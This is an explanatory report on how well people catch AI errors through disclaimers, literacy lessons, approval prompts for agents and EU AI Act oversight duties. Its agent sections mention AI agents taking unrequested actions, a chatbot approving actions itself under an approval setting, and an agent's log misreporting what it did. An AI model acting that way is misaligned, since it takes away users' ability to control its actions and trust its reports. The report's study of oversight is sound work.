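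Supporters of teaching can fairly reply that a few minutes of reading is very little instruction. Haritz and colleagues cite a review of 126 school activities on machine learning, in which almost 60% of the entries on supervised learning (training a model on labelled examples) involved little more than pressing buttons or running a model. The deeper teaching they recommend is therefore largely untried, and the French results suggest that practice with feedback is worth testing on a larger scale. Schools can require pupils to attend a two-hour workshop, but most adults who struggle with reading left school long ago. Reaching them would probably take spoken lessons in places they already go for help, such as libraries, clinics and adult-education classes.

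## Warnings that AI can make mistakes

Few adults will ever take a lesson about chatbots, but chatbots usually display a warning that AI can make mistakes. Most Americans already know this. Stronger warnings make people trust AI less, but that doesn't necessarily help them tell wrong answers from right ones. In two experiments, a short warning helped people resist an AI's wrong advice on a very easy task. When the researchers repeated one of the experiments, people who had read the warning followed nearly as much of the wrong advice as people who hadn't.

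### What the disclaimer assumes

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that products such as ChatGPT and Gemini show a generic disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes". Even an adult at the OECD's Level 1 in literacy can probably read a sentence that short. But the disclaimer helps only if the user notices it and thinks it applies to the answer on the screen. Even then, it supports only one of the five steps in a check, suspecting an error, and leaves the other four to the user.

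The warning also looks the same under every answer. The woman with the paracetamol syrup sees it under the wrong dose, just as she saw it under a good soup recipe yesterday. After a few hundred good answers, she has little reason to read it.

### What people say they check

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of a sample of 1,503 people that matched the American population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and income. The researchers work for Google and for the research arm of the Ad Council, which makes public-service advertisements. They asked respondents how familiar they were with generative AI, but did not test their knowledge of it, their reading or their digital skill.

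In the survey, 70% of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 18% said rarely and 2% said never. The warning "AI can make mistakes" gives no error rate, so only the 2%, and perhaps some of the remaining 9%, would learn anything from it.

The researchers also asked an open question about whether, why and how people check the results. Of the 890 respondents who gave usable answers, 75% mentioned checking at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always check, and 24% said they check rarely or not at all. Only 25% described comparing the output with another source, though some people may do this without having mentioned it. Others probably count rereading the answer as a check, which would not catch the wrong dose of syrup.

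People also tend to report what they think they ought to do, and they remember the checks they made better than the ones they skipped. In Yun and Bickmore's survey on health information, only 12 of 63 chatbot users said they cross-checked the answers. Much of the gap between that figure and 75% may come from how the researchers asked about checking, which is a reason not to rely on either.

Of the 890, 11% said they check when an answer looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts something they know. This saves time, but it catches only errors that the user already suspects. If a chatbot gives someone ten wrong answers and only two look odd to her, she can check those two perfectly and still accept eight errors. She can also truthfully tell a survey that she checks. Someone who knows less about the subject will find fewer of the ten odd. Kelley and colleagues see the same problem with checking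 only when suspicious.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded people's behavior instead of asking them about it. Their 199 participants, recruited through Prolific, answered six factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. Participants could look up anything, and a browser extension logged the sites they visited.

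Some participants always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did. Their decision depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, including how much they trusted them, and much less on the particular answer. Some of those who always checked had wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for the chatbot. A disclaimer would have to change settled habits, getting some users to check more and others to check less.

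Checking was not consistently linked to higher accuracy either. People who consulted a second AI tended to be more accurate, but searching the web did not predict accuracy. The people who chose to ask a second AI may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that asking one is the better method. Yazan and colleagues also found that people with more chatbot literacy, which is close to AI literacy, were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

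### The wording people prefer

Kelley and colleagues asked respondents to highlight the phrases they liked or disliked in sample disclaimers. About 1.5 people liked "AI can make mistakes" for each person who disliked it, compared with 4 for "Verify the results". The researchers advise companies to avoid repeating vague warnings to regular users and to give clear advice on checking instead.

The advice may well be right, but it is based on which phrases people like, in a survey that didn't require anyone to catch an error. People may dislike a warning because it makes work for them. Google also has an interest in less prominent warnings about its own products.

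The written comments are perhaps more useful than the ratios. Some respondents asked how they were supposed to check, and one wrote that having to check "seems to defeat the purpose of AI". For someone who turned to a chatbot because official websites are hard to read, having to "verify the results" means going back to those websites.

### Longer warnings

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a fuller warning works better than the standard one. They recruited 500 American adults through Prolific and randomly assigned 116 of them to see only "AI can make mistakes" below some chatbot conversations. The other 384 first read a series of cards about the risks of LLMs. Each card named a risk, explained it briefly and showed an example conversation about health with a note on what was wrong with the reply.

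The cards came in four versions. They covered either general or health-specific risks of LLMs, and each set came with or without extra cards on how LLMs work, for example, that they generate text by probability.

Everyone then read the same five conversations, about diabetes, depressive feelings, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating, and rated 11 statements about trusting AI for health information. Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 among people who saw only the disclaimer and 2.73 among those who read the cards. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones did. Explaining how LLMs work made no significant difference.

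The cards did not make people more confident about when to use AI. On a five-point scale, people who had read them rated their confidence at 3.85 on average and the others at 3.97, a difference that may be due to chance. In their comments, many card readers said they would be careful and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. One wrote that some replies had seemed fine "before it was pointed out what was wrong with them", but people using a real chatbot have nobody to point out the errors.

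The effect also varied by purpose. After reading the cards, people leaned more towards search engines for medical questions and for advice on living with a condition or impairment. They preferred an LLM for company when lonely, whether or not they had read the cards.

The researchers measured AI literacy with two questions from an existing test, one on what an LLM is and one on how to treat the information it provides. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those with lower scores trusted AI more and were more confident about when to use it. The cards also had a larger effect on people with lower scores. The rough estimates below combine the average effects with the reported differences by test score (0.31 points of trust and 0.42 points of confidence for each correct answer), assuming that the effect changes linearly with test score.

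| Correct answers out of two | Effect of the cards on trust | Effect of the cards on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −0.1 | +0.3 |

Zhou and colleagues hoped the cards would raise confidence, but the cards seem to have done so only for people who already knew something about AI. A fall in confidence may still be an improvement for someone who had been among the most certain and got both questions wrong. Confidence is a doubtful goal in any case, because in the law-school experiment it was a poor guide to which of people's answers were right.

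A two-question test is very crude, and one lucky guess moves a person down a row in the table. The researchers tested at least ten such differences between people, so the result for trust, which is only just significant, could be due to chance. The result for confidence is less likely to be. About 55% of participants had a bachelor's degree or more, and all of them had completed at least 99% of their earlier tasks on Prolific. The study did not measure reading, numeracy or general digital skill.

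A larger limitation is that participants never had to accept or reject an answer. The experiment shows that people who read the cards trusted AI less, but not that they would have made fewer mistakes with it. It also compared the cards only with the standard disclaimer and had no comparison between the disclaimer and no warning, so we can't tell whether the disclaimer has any effect.

### Why lower trust can make things worse

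A user in an earlier example accepted 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, a discernment of 0.3. If a warning leads him to reject a tenth of the answers he would otherwise have accepted, but doesn't help him tell which are wrong, he will accept 81% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, and his discernment will fall to 0.27.

With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, he catches 0.6 more errors in every 100 answers and throws away 8.1 more right answers. In the notation of the break-even condition, where p is the assistant's accuracy, a and w are the shares of right and wrong answers he accepted before the warning, and E and R are the costs of acting on a wrong answer and rejecting a right one, these extra rejections do more good than harm only if

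E / R > [p / (1 − p)] × (a / w)

For this user, that is 9 × 1.5, or 13.5. The formula doesn't depend on how far trust falls, so a stronger warning of this kind has a larger effect, whether good or bad, but is no easier to justify than a weak one. The child's dose of paracetamol passes this test easily, and the benefit claim fails it.

A warning improves discernment only if it makes people examine the answer more closely and they can recognize what is wrong with it. There is some evidence that warnings can do this. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) studied how a warning affects people's perception of LLM text with different degrees of hallucination. Kelley and colleagues mention it among several designs that have often improved measures such as how many errors people detect. Experiments with a faulty medical assistant give more detail on when warnings improve discernment.

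### Three experiments with a faulty assistant

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to imagine being clinicians looking for an invented disease. Participants classified pictures of tissue samples as positive or negative by judging whether each had more dark cells or more light ones. A supposed AI system gave a recommendation next to each picture. It was right for 50 of the 60 pictures and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same 60–40 split of colours. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without recommendations.

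In the first experiment, with 175 students, some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and others read nothing about its accuracy. In the second, with 198 people recruited through Prolific, half read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third repeated the second with 243 new people and added a group who read the warning but worked without AI throughout. The researchers did not measure participants' reading, numeracy, digital skill or knowledge of AI.

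| Experiment | Wrong advice followed, with a warning | Wrong advice followed, without a warning | Later errors on such pictures, with a warning | Later errors on such pictures, without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ("20% wrong") | 13% | 29% | 7% | 19% |
| Second (general warning) | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| Third (general warning) | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

Another group of students in the first experiment read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which is the same information as a warning that 20% were wrong. They followed 20% of the wrong advice, a rate that did not differ reliably from that of either of the other groups.

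The first two experiments are encouraging because people who read a warning still accepted about 98% of the right advice. Their discernment was therefore at least 0.8, compared with about 0.7 for people without a warning. However, the pupils who took the Estonian lesson rejected nearly twice as many right answers as other pupils.

The difference is likely because the task was so easy. In the third experiment, people working without AI got only 4% of the critical pictures wrong. The warning gave people a reason to look at the picture, and looking was enough to tell whether the AI was wrong. The Estonian pupils had to solve a maths puzzle to know whether ChatGPT was wrong, and the woman with the syrup has to fetch the bottle and do some arithmetic.

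Even on this task, the warning had little effect in the third experiment. People who read it followed 32% of the wrong advice, compared with 35% for people who didn't, and the difference isn't significant. Both groups did far worse on the pictures with wrong advice than people with no AI. The second and third experiments used the same warning, so it is probably fairest to pool their results, which show people following about 24% of the wrong advice with the warning and 32% without it.

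Vicente and Matute put more weight on the errors people made after they switched the AI off. In the third experiment, people who had not read the warning still made significantly more errors than the group that had worked alone, while people who had read it did not. The researchers conclude that the warning protected people from picking up the AI's bias. That may be true, and people who had read the warning made fewer of these later errors in all three experiments, but in the third the difference between those who had read it (15%) and those who had not (24%) was not significant.

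In the third experiment, 85% of the participants who read the warning and 81% of those who didn't said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's advice. On average, they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They knew more about the AI's mistakes than a disclaimer would have told them, but as a group they still followed about a third of the wrong advice.

### Friendly answers and a button for checking

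A chatbot's conversational style can weaken the effect of its disclaimer. Liao and Sundar examined in *Chat but Verify* whether this style makes people more likely to believe misinformation, and whether giving them a way to verify the answer helps. McVerry (2026) describes the results in a Penn State news article, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

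The 477 participants believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each submitted one question from a prepared list, received an answer containing false information and rated how credible the chatbot was. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. People found the information more credible when the chatbot wrote more conversationally, even when the information was blatantly wrong.

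The researchers also varied what accompanied the answer. Some people saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, much like the standard disclaimer. Others had a button for checking whether evidence backed the answer. Some of them had to click it to continue, and for others it was optional. The rest saw neither the icon nor the button. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of the people who had the choice clicked it.

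Every answer in the experiment contained false information, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. The experiment therefore can't show whether people with the button would trust correct answers as well as reject wrong ones. A working button should help with both because its results would differ for true and false claims, whereas a disclaimer never changes. Most of the protection would come from the system behind the button, and the user would only have to click and read the result. This is much easier for someone with weak digital skills than finding an official website, but when the check is optional, about half the users would go without it. McVerry's article gives no results by literacy or knowledge of AI.

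Yazan and colleagues found a similar effect of tone in their experiment, where the chatbot was right half the time. They randomly assigned participants to a warm or neutral chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed more with the warm version than with the neutral one. This resembles what happened when a chatbot told Indian health workers stories about their colleagues. But Yazan and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Xiao and colleagues in which warmth did not increase people's acceptance of chatbots.

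The researchers may disagree partly because they measured different things. Yazan and colleagues describe the influence of warmth as indirect, working through agreement with wrong answers. If so, warmth could lead people to agree with more of a chatbot's mistakes without making them more accepting of it in general, and a measure of acceptance would miss that effect.

### Making people stop and think

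Designers can also build a pause into the interface, for example by asking for the user's own answer before showing the AI's. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that these steps can reduce overreliance, but add that the effects of cognitive forcing and similar measures vary across tasks and users.

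Answering before seeing the AI's answer gives people something to compare it with, but doesn't supply knowledge they lack. Participants in the loan experiment answered first and still accepted most of the wrong recommendations. The reflection prompt in Ren's experiment reduced overreliance, but the participants were undergraduates working on reasoning tasks, and they could benefit from stopping to think.

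People with weaker skills may gain less from these warnings, partly because stopping to check an answer takes them longer. At the speeds the OECD measured, an adult in the middle of Level 1 in literacy would need about two minutes to reread an answer of 20 sentences, while the strongest readers would need about 80 seconds. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people with a lower need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking hard less than others do, were less confident about when to use AI after seeing the risk cards than similar people who had seen only the disclaimer. Participants rated their own need for cognition, which is not the same as literacy, but the result suggests that a warning designed to provoke thought can just leave some people unsure.

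Zhou and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, tying each warning to something the user can do, such as an explanation of why this kind of question is difficult for the system, a pointer to another source or advice on when to ask a professional. For the syrup, the warning might be a line under the dose asking the woman to find the number of milligrams in 5 ml on her bottle and compare it with the number the chatbot assumed. That would give her a reason to be suspicious and a source to check, and she would only have to match two numbers instead of doing a calculation.

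Only someone who knows where the answer is likely to go wrong can write such a warning. A developer who knows this about syrups could instead have the chatbot ask for the syrup's strength before giving a dose, much as the Wayfinding AI asked clarifying questions. The user might then have no error to catch.

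## Asking users to approve what an AI agent does

A chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an AI agent acts for the user, for example by buying things, sending messages, deleting files or filling in forms. Many agents therefore show approval prompts, which ask the user to allow or refuse an action before it happens. In three experiments, people approved 24% to 86% of harmful or unrequested actions. None of the experiments measured reading, numeracy or general digital skill.

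### What the prompts ask

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a manual mode in which the browser agent pauses before each action and offers three choices: "Allow all for this website", "Allow this time only" and "Deny". According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Gemini, the agent in Google's browser, first shows a plan, and the user clicks "Start Task" if the plan is right. Gemini then aims to ask again before steps such as sending a message or submitting a form, and it may ask the user to take over for a payment.

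| Prompt | What the user has to understand |
|---|---|
| "Allow this time only" | What the next action will do, and whether it is part of the request |
| "Allow all for this website" | What else the agent could do on that site later, and how to withdraw the permission |
| "Start Task" | Whether the plan matches the request, and which personal details the agent may share with websites |
| A request to confirm a message or form | Whether the recipient, dates, amounts and other details are right |
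| "Take over task" | How to finish the step without the agent |

Suppose the woman with the paracetamol syrup asks an agent to order a bottle for her four-year-old, and it chooses the stronger syrup for older children. A prompt to approve "paracetamol syrup, 100 ml" would look right to her. She could check the order before approving it, but she would have to know that syrups come in different strengths and find the strength on the shop's page.

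Google warns that Gemini may make ordinary mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button, ordering the wrong quantity or reporting that it has finished when it hasn't. It also tells users, "You're responsible for Gemini's actions during a task". AARP, an American organisation for older people, says that Operator, an earlier agent from OpenAI, spent $31 on a dozen eggs.

Users may not get a prompt where they expect one. OpenAI promises in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* that ChatGPT asks permission before "actions of consequence". For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that ChatGPT's agent mode opened Gmail freely and gave them no way to approve or deny its actions. Both accounts could be true if ChatGPT doesn't treat opening someone's e-mail as consequential, but a user who disagrees would have no chance to refuse.

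### Approving what nobody asked for

The experiment closest to everyday use comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Its 113 American participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant as it sorted an inbox, arranged a ride to the airport and finished planning a trip. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them. Each prompt described the action in plain words, such as "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip".

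One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the unrequested ones, a discernment of about 0.54. Most of them (88%) let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, an unrequested action that many people might welcome. Excluding that call, they approved 32% of the unrequested actions. About a third let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and about a third let it read their private messages.

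The participants had no real money or files at stake, which may have made them less careful. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. But these prompts were easier than many real ones, because each clearly described a single action that the user only had to compare with the request.

Sometimes the approval prompt doesn't contain the information the user needs to make the decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and asks to send it. The auditor is the right recipient and the file name looks normal, so the user can't see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

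The researchers showed 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. They assigned 20 people to each of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Discernment | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.37 | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 0.47 | 23 seconds |
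| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 0.55 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.62 | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last version showed the user that the attachment came from the raw invoices and that sending it would pass those invoices to the auditor. The user still had to decide whether that broke the instruction. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, so the experiment is better evidence for giving people the relevant facts than for any way of arranging them.

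Better prompts also lead users to reject more good requests and take longer to decide. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are bad and people behave as they did in the experiment. If the fullest prompt replaced the short description, users would reject about 3 more bad requests and about 58 more good ones, and would spend nearly five more hours deciding. Even ignoring the time, this is worthwhile only if approving a bad request does at least about 19 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That may be true when an agent asks to delete family photographs, but probably not when it asks to order a pizza.

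### Mistakes in the agent's work

People also miss mistakes when they review what an agent has done. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm asked a web agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The agent gave a wrong answer in ten of the 12 completed attempts. In six, it had guessed the price of a youth ticket, and only three of the users noticed. Another participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed the log, though the basket contained only two.

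The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with 12 other employees. Judging from the published averages, people accepted 11 of 24 wrong results with both the new display and the old one. But when they accepted a wrong result, their average confidence was higher with the new display (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). A clearer account of an agent's work can therefore reassure people without helping them find its mistakes.

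In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an AI agent were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared people by programming skill rather than digital literacy. The researchers gave 36 people tasks to complete with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code had a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks, and participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. However, participants rated their own ability, and only six were beginners and seven advanced. Experience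 with AI agents made no clear difference.

In 79% of the cases where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily identified faults when a check visibly failed, which suggests their main difficulty was knowing when to look.

### Habituation and browser warnings

Habituation means people respond less to something the more often they see it. Someone who has clicked "allow" fifty times without trouble may stop reading the prompt. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said this happened to them, especially under time pressure.

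Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure doesn't show carelessness by itself, since a perfect checker would also approve 97% if 97% of the actions were safe. In a more informative experiment, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

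The fall is consistent with habituation, but tiredness could also explain it, and people who click quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The testers also had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts. It doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused, so we don't know how well they could tell safe commands from unsafe ones.

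Seeing an agent fail may make users more careful only briefly. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task without a defect came in between. The second figure comes from only a few people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Frequent prompts can also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a technical command but not how it would affect the user's files.

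Web browsers had a similar problem years earlier. They warn people about sites that may steal passwords or install harmful software, and about sites whose security certificate they can't verify. Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how people responded to more than 25 million of these warnings. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about harmful sites and a quarter of Chrome's. They also continued past a third of Firefox's certificate warnings and, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70% of security alerts* (2013), 70.2% of Chrome's.

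Some of those people may have been right to continue. The researchers said that users were either ignoring valid warnings or had grown tired of receiving so many invalid ones. CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue* reports that they advised designers to show fewer alerts. Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning with visual cues that steer people towards the safe choice, and the share who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

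People can therefore take a warning seriously, especially if its design makes the safe choice obvious. Approval prompts are harder to design this way because the right response to an agent's request is usually to allow it, while the safe response to a browser warning is nearly always to turn back. Making "Deny" the prominent button would mostly interrupt useful work, and software that could identify the few bad requests could block them without asking the user.

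### Users with weaker skills

The programming result suggests that people who know the task catch more of an agent's mistakes, as experienced radiologists did with faulty suggestions. It doesn't show how well people who read slowly or struggle with websites would catch them. Yan recruited people who don't work in software through an online testing service, and Hossain and colleagues recruited through social media, so both samples probably included few people with very weak digital skills.

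Weak readers would probably find the most informative prompts the hardest to use. Those prompts took the volunteers about twice as long as the short ones, and people who read slowly would need even more time. Some people who can't follow a prompt may refuse it, so the agent never finishes the job. Others may approve everything because they have no other way to get it done.

An agent is most useful to people who can't easily do a task themselves, but those people will also find it harder to check its work. A man who asks an agent to complete a benefit form because he finds the questions confusing will struggle to tell whether its answers are right. Supervising an agent requires reading and some knowledge of the subject. OpenAI advertises that agent mode "does not require technical skills", which may be true of starting a task.

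### Asking less of the user

Makers of AI agents can reduce the number of decisions users face or limit the damage from a bad one, but users still have something to do in either case.

| Safeguard | How it works | What it still asks of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer prompts | The agent asks only about sensitive actions | Judging the remaining prompts, and noticing mistakes made without one |
| Standing rules | The user chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance | Foreseeing what a rule will cover |
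| Automated review | Software blocks actions that it judges dangerous | Answering the cases it passes on, and catching those it misses |
| Forbidden actions | The agent can't make purchases, for example | Completing those steps without it |
| Spending limit | The agent can't spend more than a set amount | Choosing the amount, and checking smaller purchases |
| Undo | The user can reverse an action afterwards | Noticing the mistake in time |

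Asking users about fewer actions is sensible, but it doesn't necessarily make them more careful. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent that asks before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in a connected service, which could mean many prompts. In a second group in Yan's experiment, a model let eight harmless actions through and asked participants about only ten. They approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. The difference may be due to chance, but there was no sign of an improvement.

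Asking users to approve a whole plan may work better than asking them to approve each step. Anthropic reports that its users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The 39% suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't measure errors caught, because some users presumably reject a plan when they prefer another approach.

A third group of 35 people in Yan's experiment set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and private information, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Even so, 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead, most of them because participants approved them when asked. Yan added people to this group after the random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them. Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups, so feeling in control is a poor guide to whether a safeguard works.

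The evidence for automated review is stronger. Anthropic's own reviewing software blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught 6 of the 116 that the software missed, so adding their decisions would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point. Anthropic made this review the default for individual and team users of its coding agent in August 2026. It doesn't report how many safe commands the software blocked in the experiment. Hossain and colleagues tested their software without users, and they report its effect on both forbidden actions and legitimate tasks. With one agent, it cut forbidden actions from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, while legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120.

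Automated review can also hide decisions from the user. Michael and Roesner found that under a setting called "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an e-mail draft. Anthropic advises people using automatic approval in its browser agent to "stay close" when money, messages or important files are involved, so users are still responsible for checking the actions where a mistake would do the most harm.

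Forbidding an action requires no judgment from the user. Anthropic's browser agent can't make purchases or permanently delete files in any mode. The ban on purchases is effectively a spending limit of zero. A limit of $20 per purchase would have stopped the $31 eggs. In Yan's simulated day, it would have stopped a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested but allowed the $12 insurance. It would also have blocked the $35 ride that the user had asked for.

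Undo reduces the harm of approving a wrong action, so agents need fewer prompts for actions that users can reverse. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, though the study didn't test one. Undo can't make a recipient forget a private message, and it works only if the user notices the mistake. A shopper will probably notice paying $31 for eggs, but someone whose agent enters the wrong date on a benefit form may find out only when the office rejects the claim.

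## Legal duties that rely on human oversight

Google tells people who use its browser agent that they are responsible for what it does. European law puts more of the responsibility on organisations, which must assign trained people to oversee high-risk AI systems from December 2027. These rules do little for someone using a chatbot at home, and researchers disagree about whether even trained overseers can do what the law expects. In a small Canadian case, an airline had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled, even though the right answer was one click away.

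### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

The AI Act (2024) has its most detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in regulated products and AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, cite a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

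Article 14 applies to providers, the companies that develop AI systems and sell them under their own names. They must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises what the overseers must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and can't do
- stay alert to automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output
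- stop the system.

None of these abilities involves comparing the output with an independent source, which is how the woman with the paracetamol syrup would catch the wrong dose. The Act does require such a check for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, according to the text of Article 14 in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025).

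Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a reading, numeracy or AI literacy test for overseers, or a minimum share of errors they must catch.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive purposes such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A company that lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't change the design. Well after 2027, some people will therefore still be overseeing systems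 that nobody had to design for oversight.

### The duty to support AI literacy

Article 4 of the AI Act covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. The Digital Omnibus weakened it from 27 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording side by side.

| | Old Article 4 | New Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| What providers and deployers must do | Take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" | Take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" |
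| Whose literacy | Staff and others who operate or use AI systems on the organisation's behalf | The same people |
| Level they must reach | "Sufficient", which the article doesn't define | No specific level for any individual |

Under both versions, organisations are to take account of people's knowledge, experience and education, and of the people on whom they will use the system. The new version also requires the Commission and national governments to help, for instance by publishing practical examples. The European Union says it made the change because a strict duty didn't suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular.

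interface, a European think tank, argues that the softer duty reduces companies' legal exposure but leaves "AI literacy" as vague as before. That seems right. An employer could probably comply by giving staff a text like the one in the Estonian experiment, which made pupils more cautious without clearly helping them to catch errors. But the old version didn't require employers to measure errors either, so the change may make little difference to how well staff check AI outputs.

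### People outside an organisation

The EU AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. This is sensible, because individuals should not be fined for failing to train themselves. But it also means that no organisation has to provide a competent person to oversee how these users act on AI's answers.

| Who is checking the AI | Must somebody provide a competent overseer? | Must somebody support the user's AI literacy? |
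|---|---|---|
| A recruiter using a high-risk hiring tool | Yes, the employer, from December 2027 | Yes, the employer |
| An office worker using an ordinary chatbot for work | No | Yes, the employer |
| A customer using an airline's chatbot | No | No, only that of the airline's staff |
| A mother asking a chatbot about a dose | No | No, only that of the chatbot company's staff |

The EU AI Act's definition of AI literacy covers "affected persons" as well as providers and deployers, but Article 4 creates no duty to teach affected persons. A bank that trains staff to run a customer chatbot should consider that some of its customers have trouble reading, though it doesn't have to teach those customers anything.

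A provider's design duties still apply when a private person uses a high-risk system, such as some medical software. A general chatbot probably doesn't become high-risk just because someone asks it about a medicine, since the classification depends largely on what the provider says the system is for. The Act does require that the mother be told she is dealing with an AI. According to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, the Omnibus didn't postpone this duty. The notice gives her even less information than "AI can make mistakes", and it doesn't help her find the strength of the syrup.

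### Requiring people to be aware of a bias

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will treat this as a duty to put a notice in the manual. The aviation research supports their worry, since the pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire message knew that such a message wasn't enough reason to do so.

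The duty also falls on the provider, which controls only some of the causes of automation bias. The provider can improve the screen and the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases an overseer handles in a day, how much time she has for each and whether anyone holds her accountable. Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read it as requiring deployers to address the causes they control. They also want courts to read Article 14 as requiring measures that work, which is a plausible reading because Article 14 uses the word "effectively".

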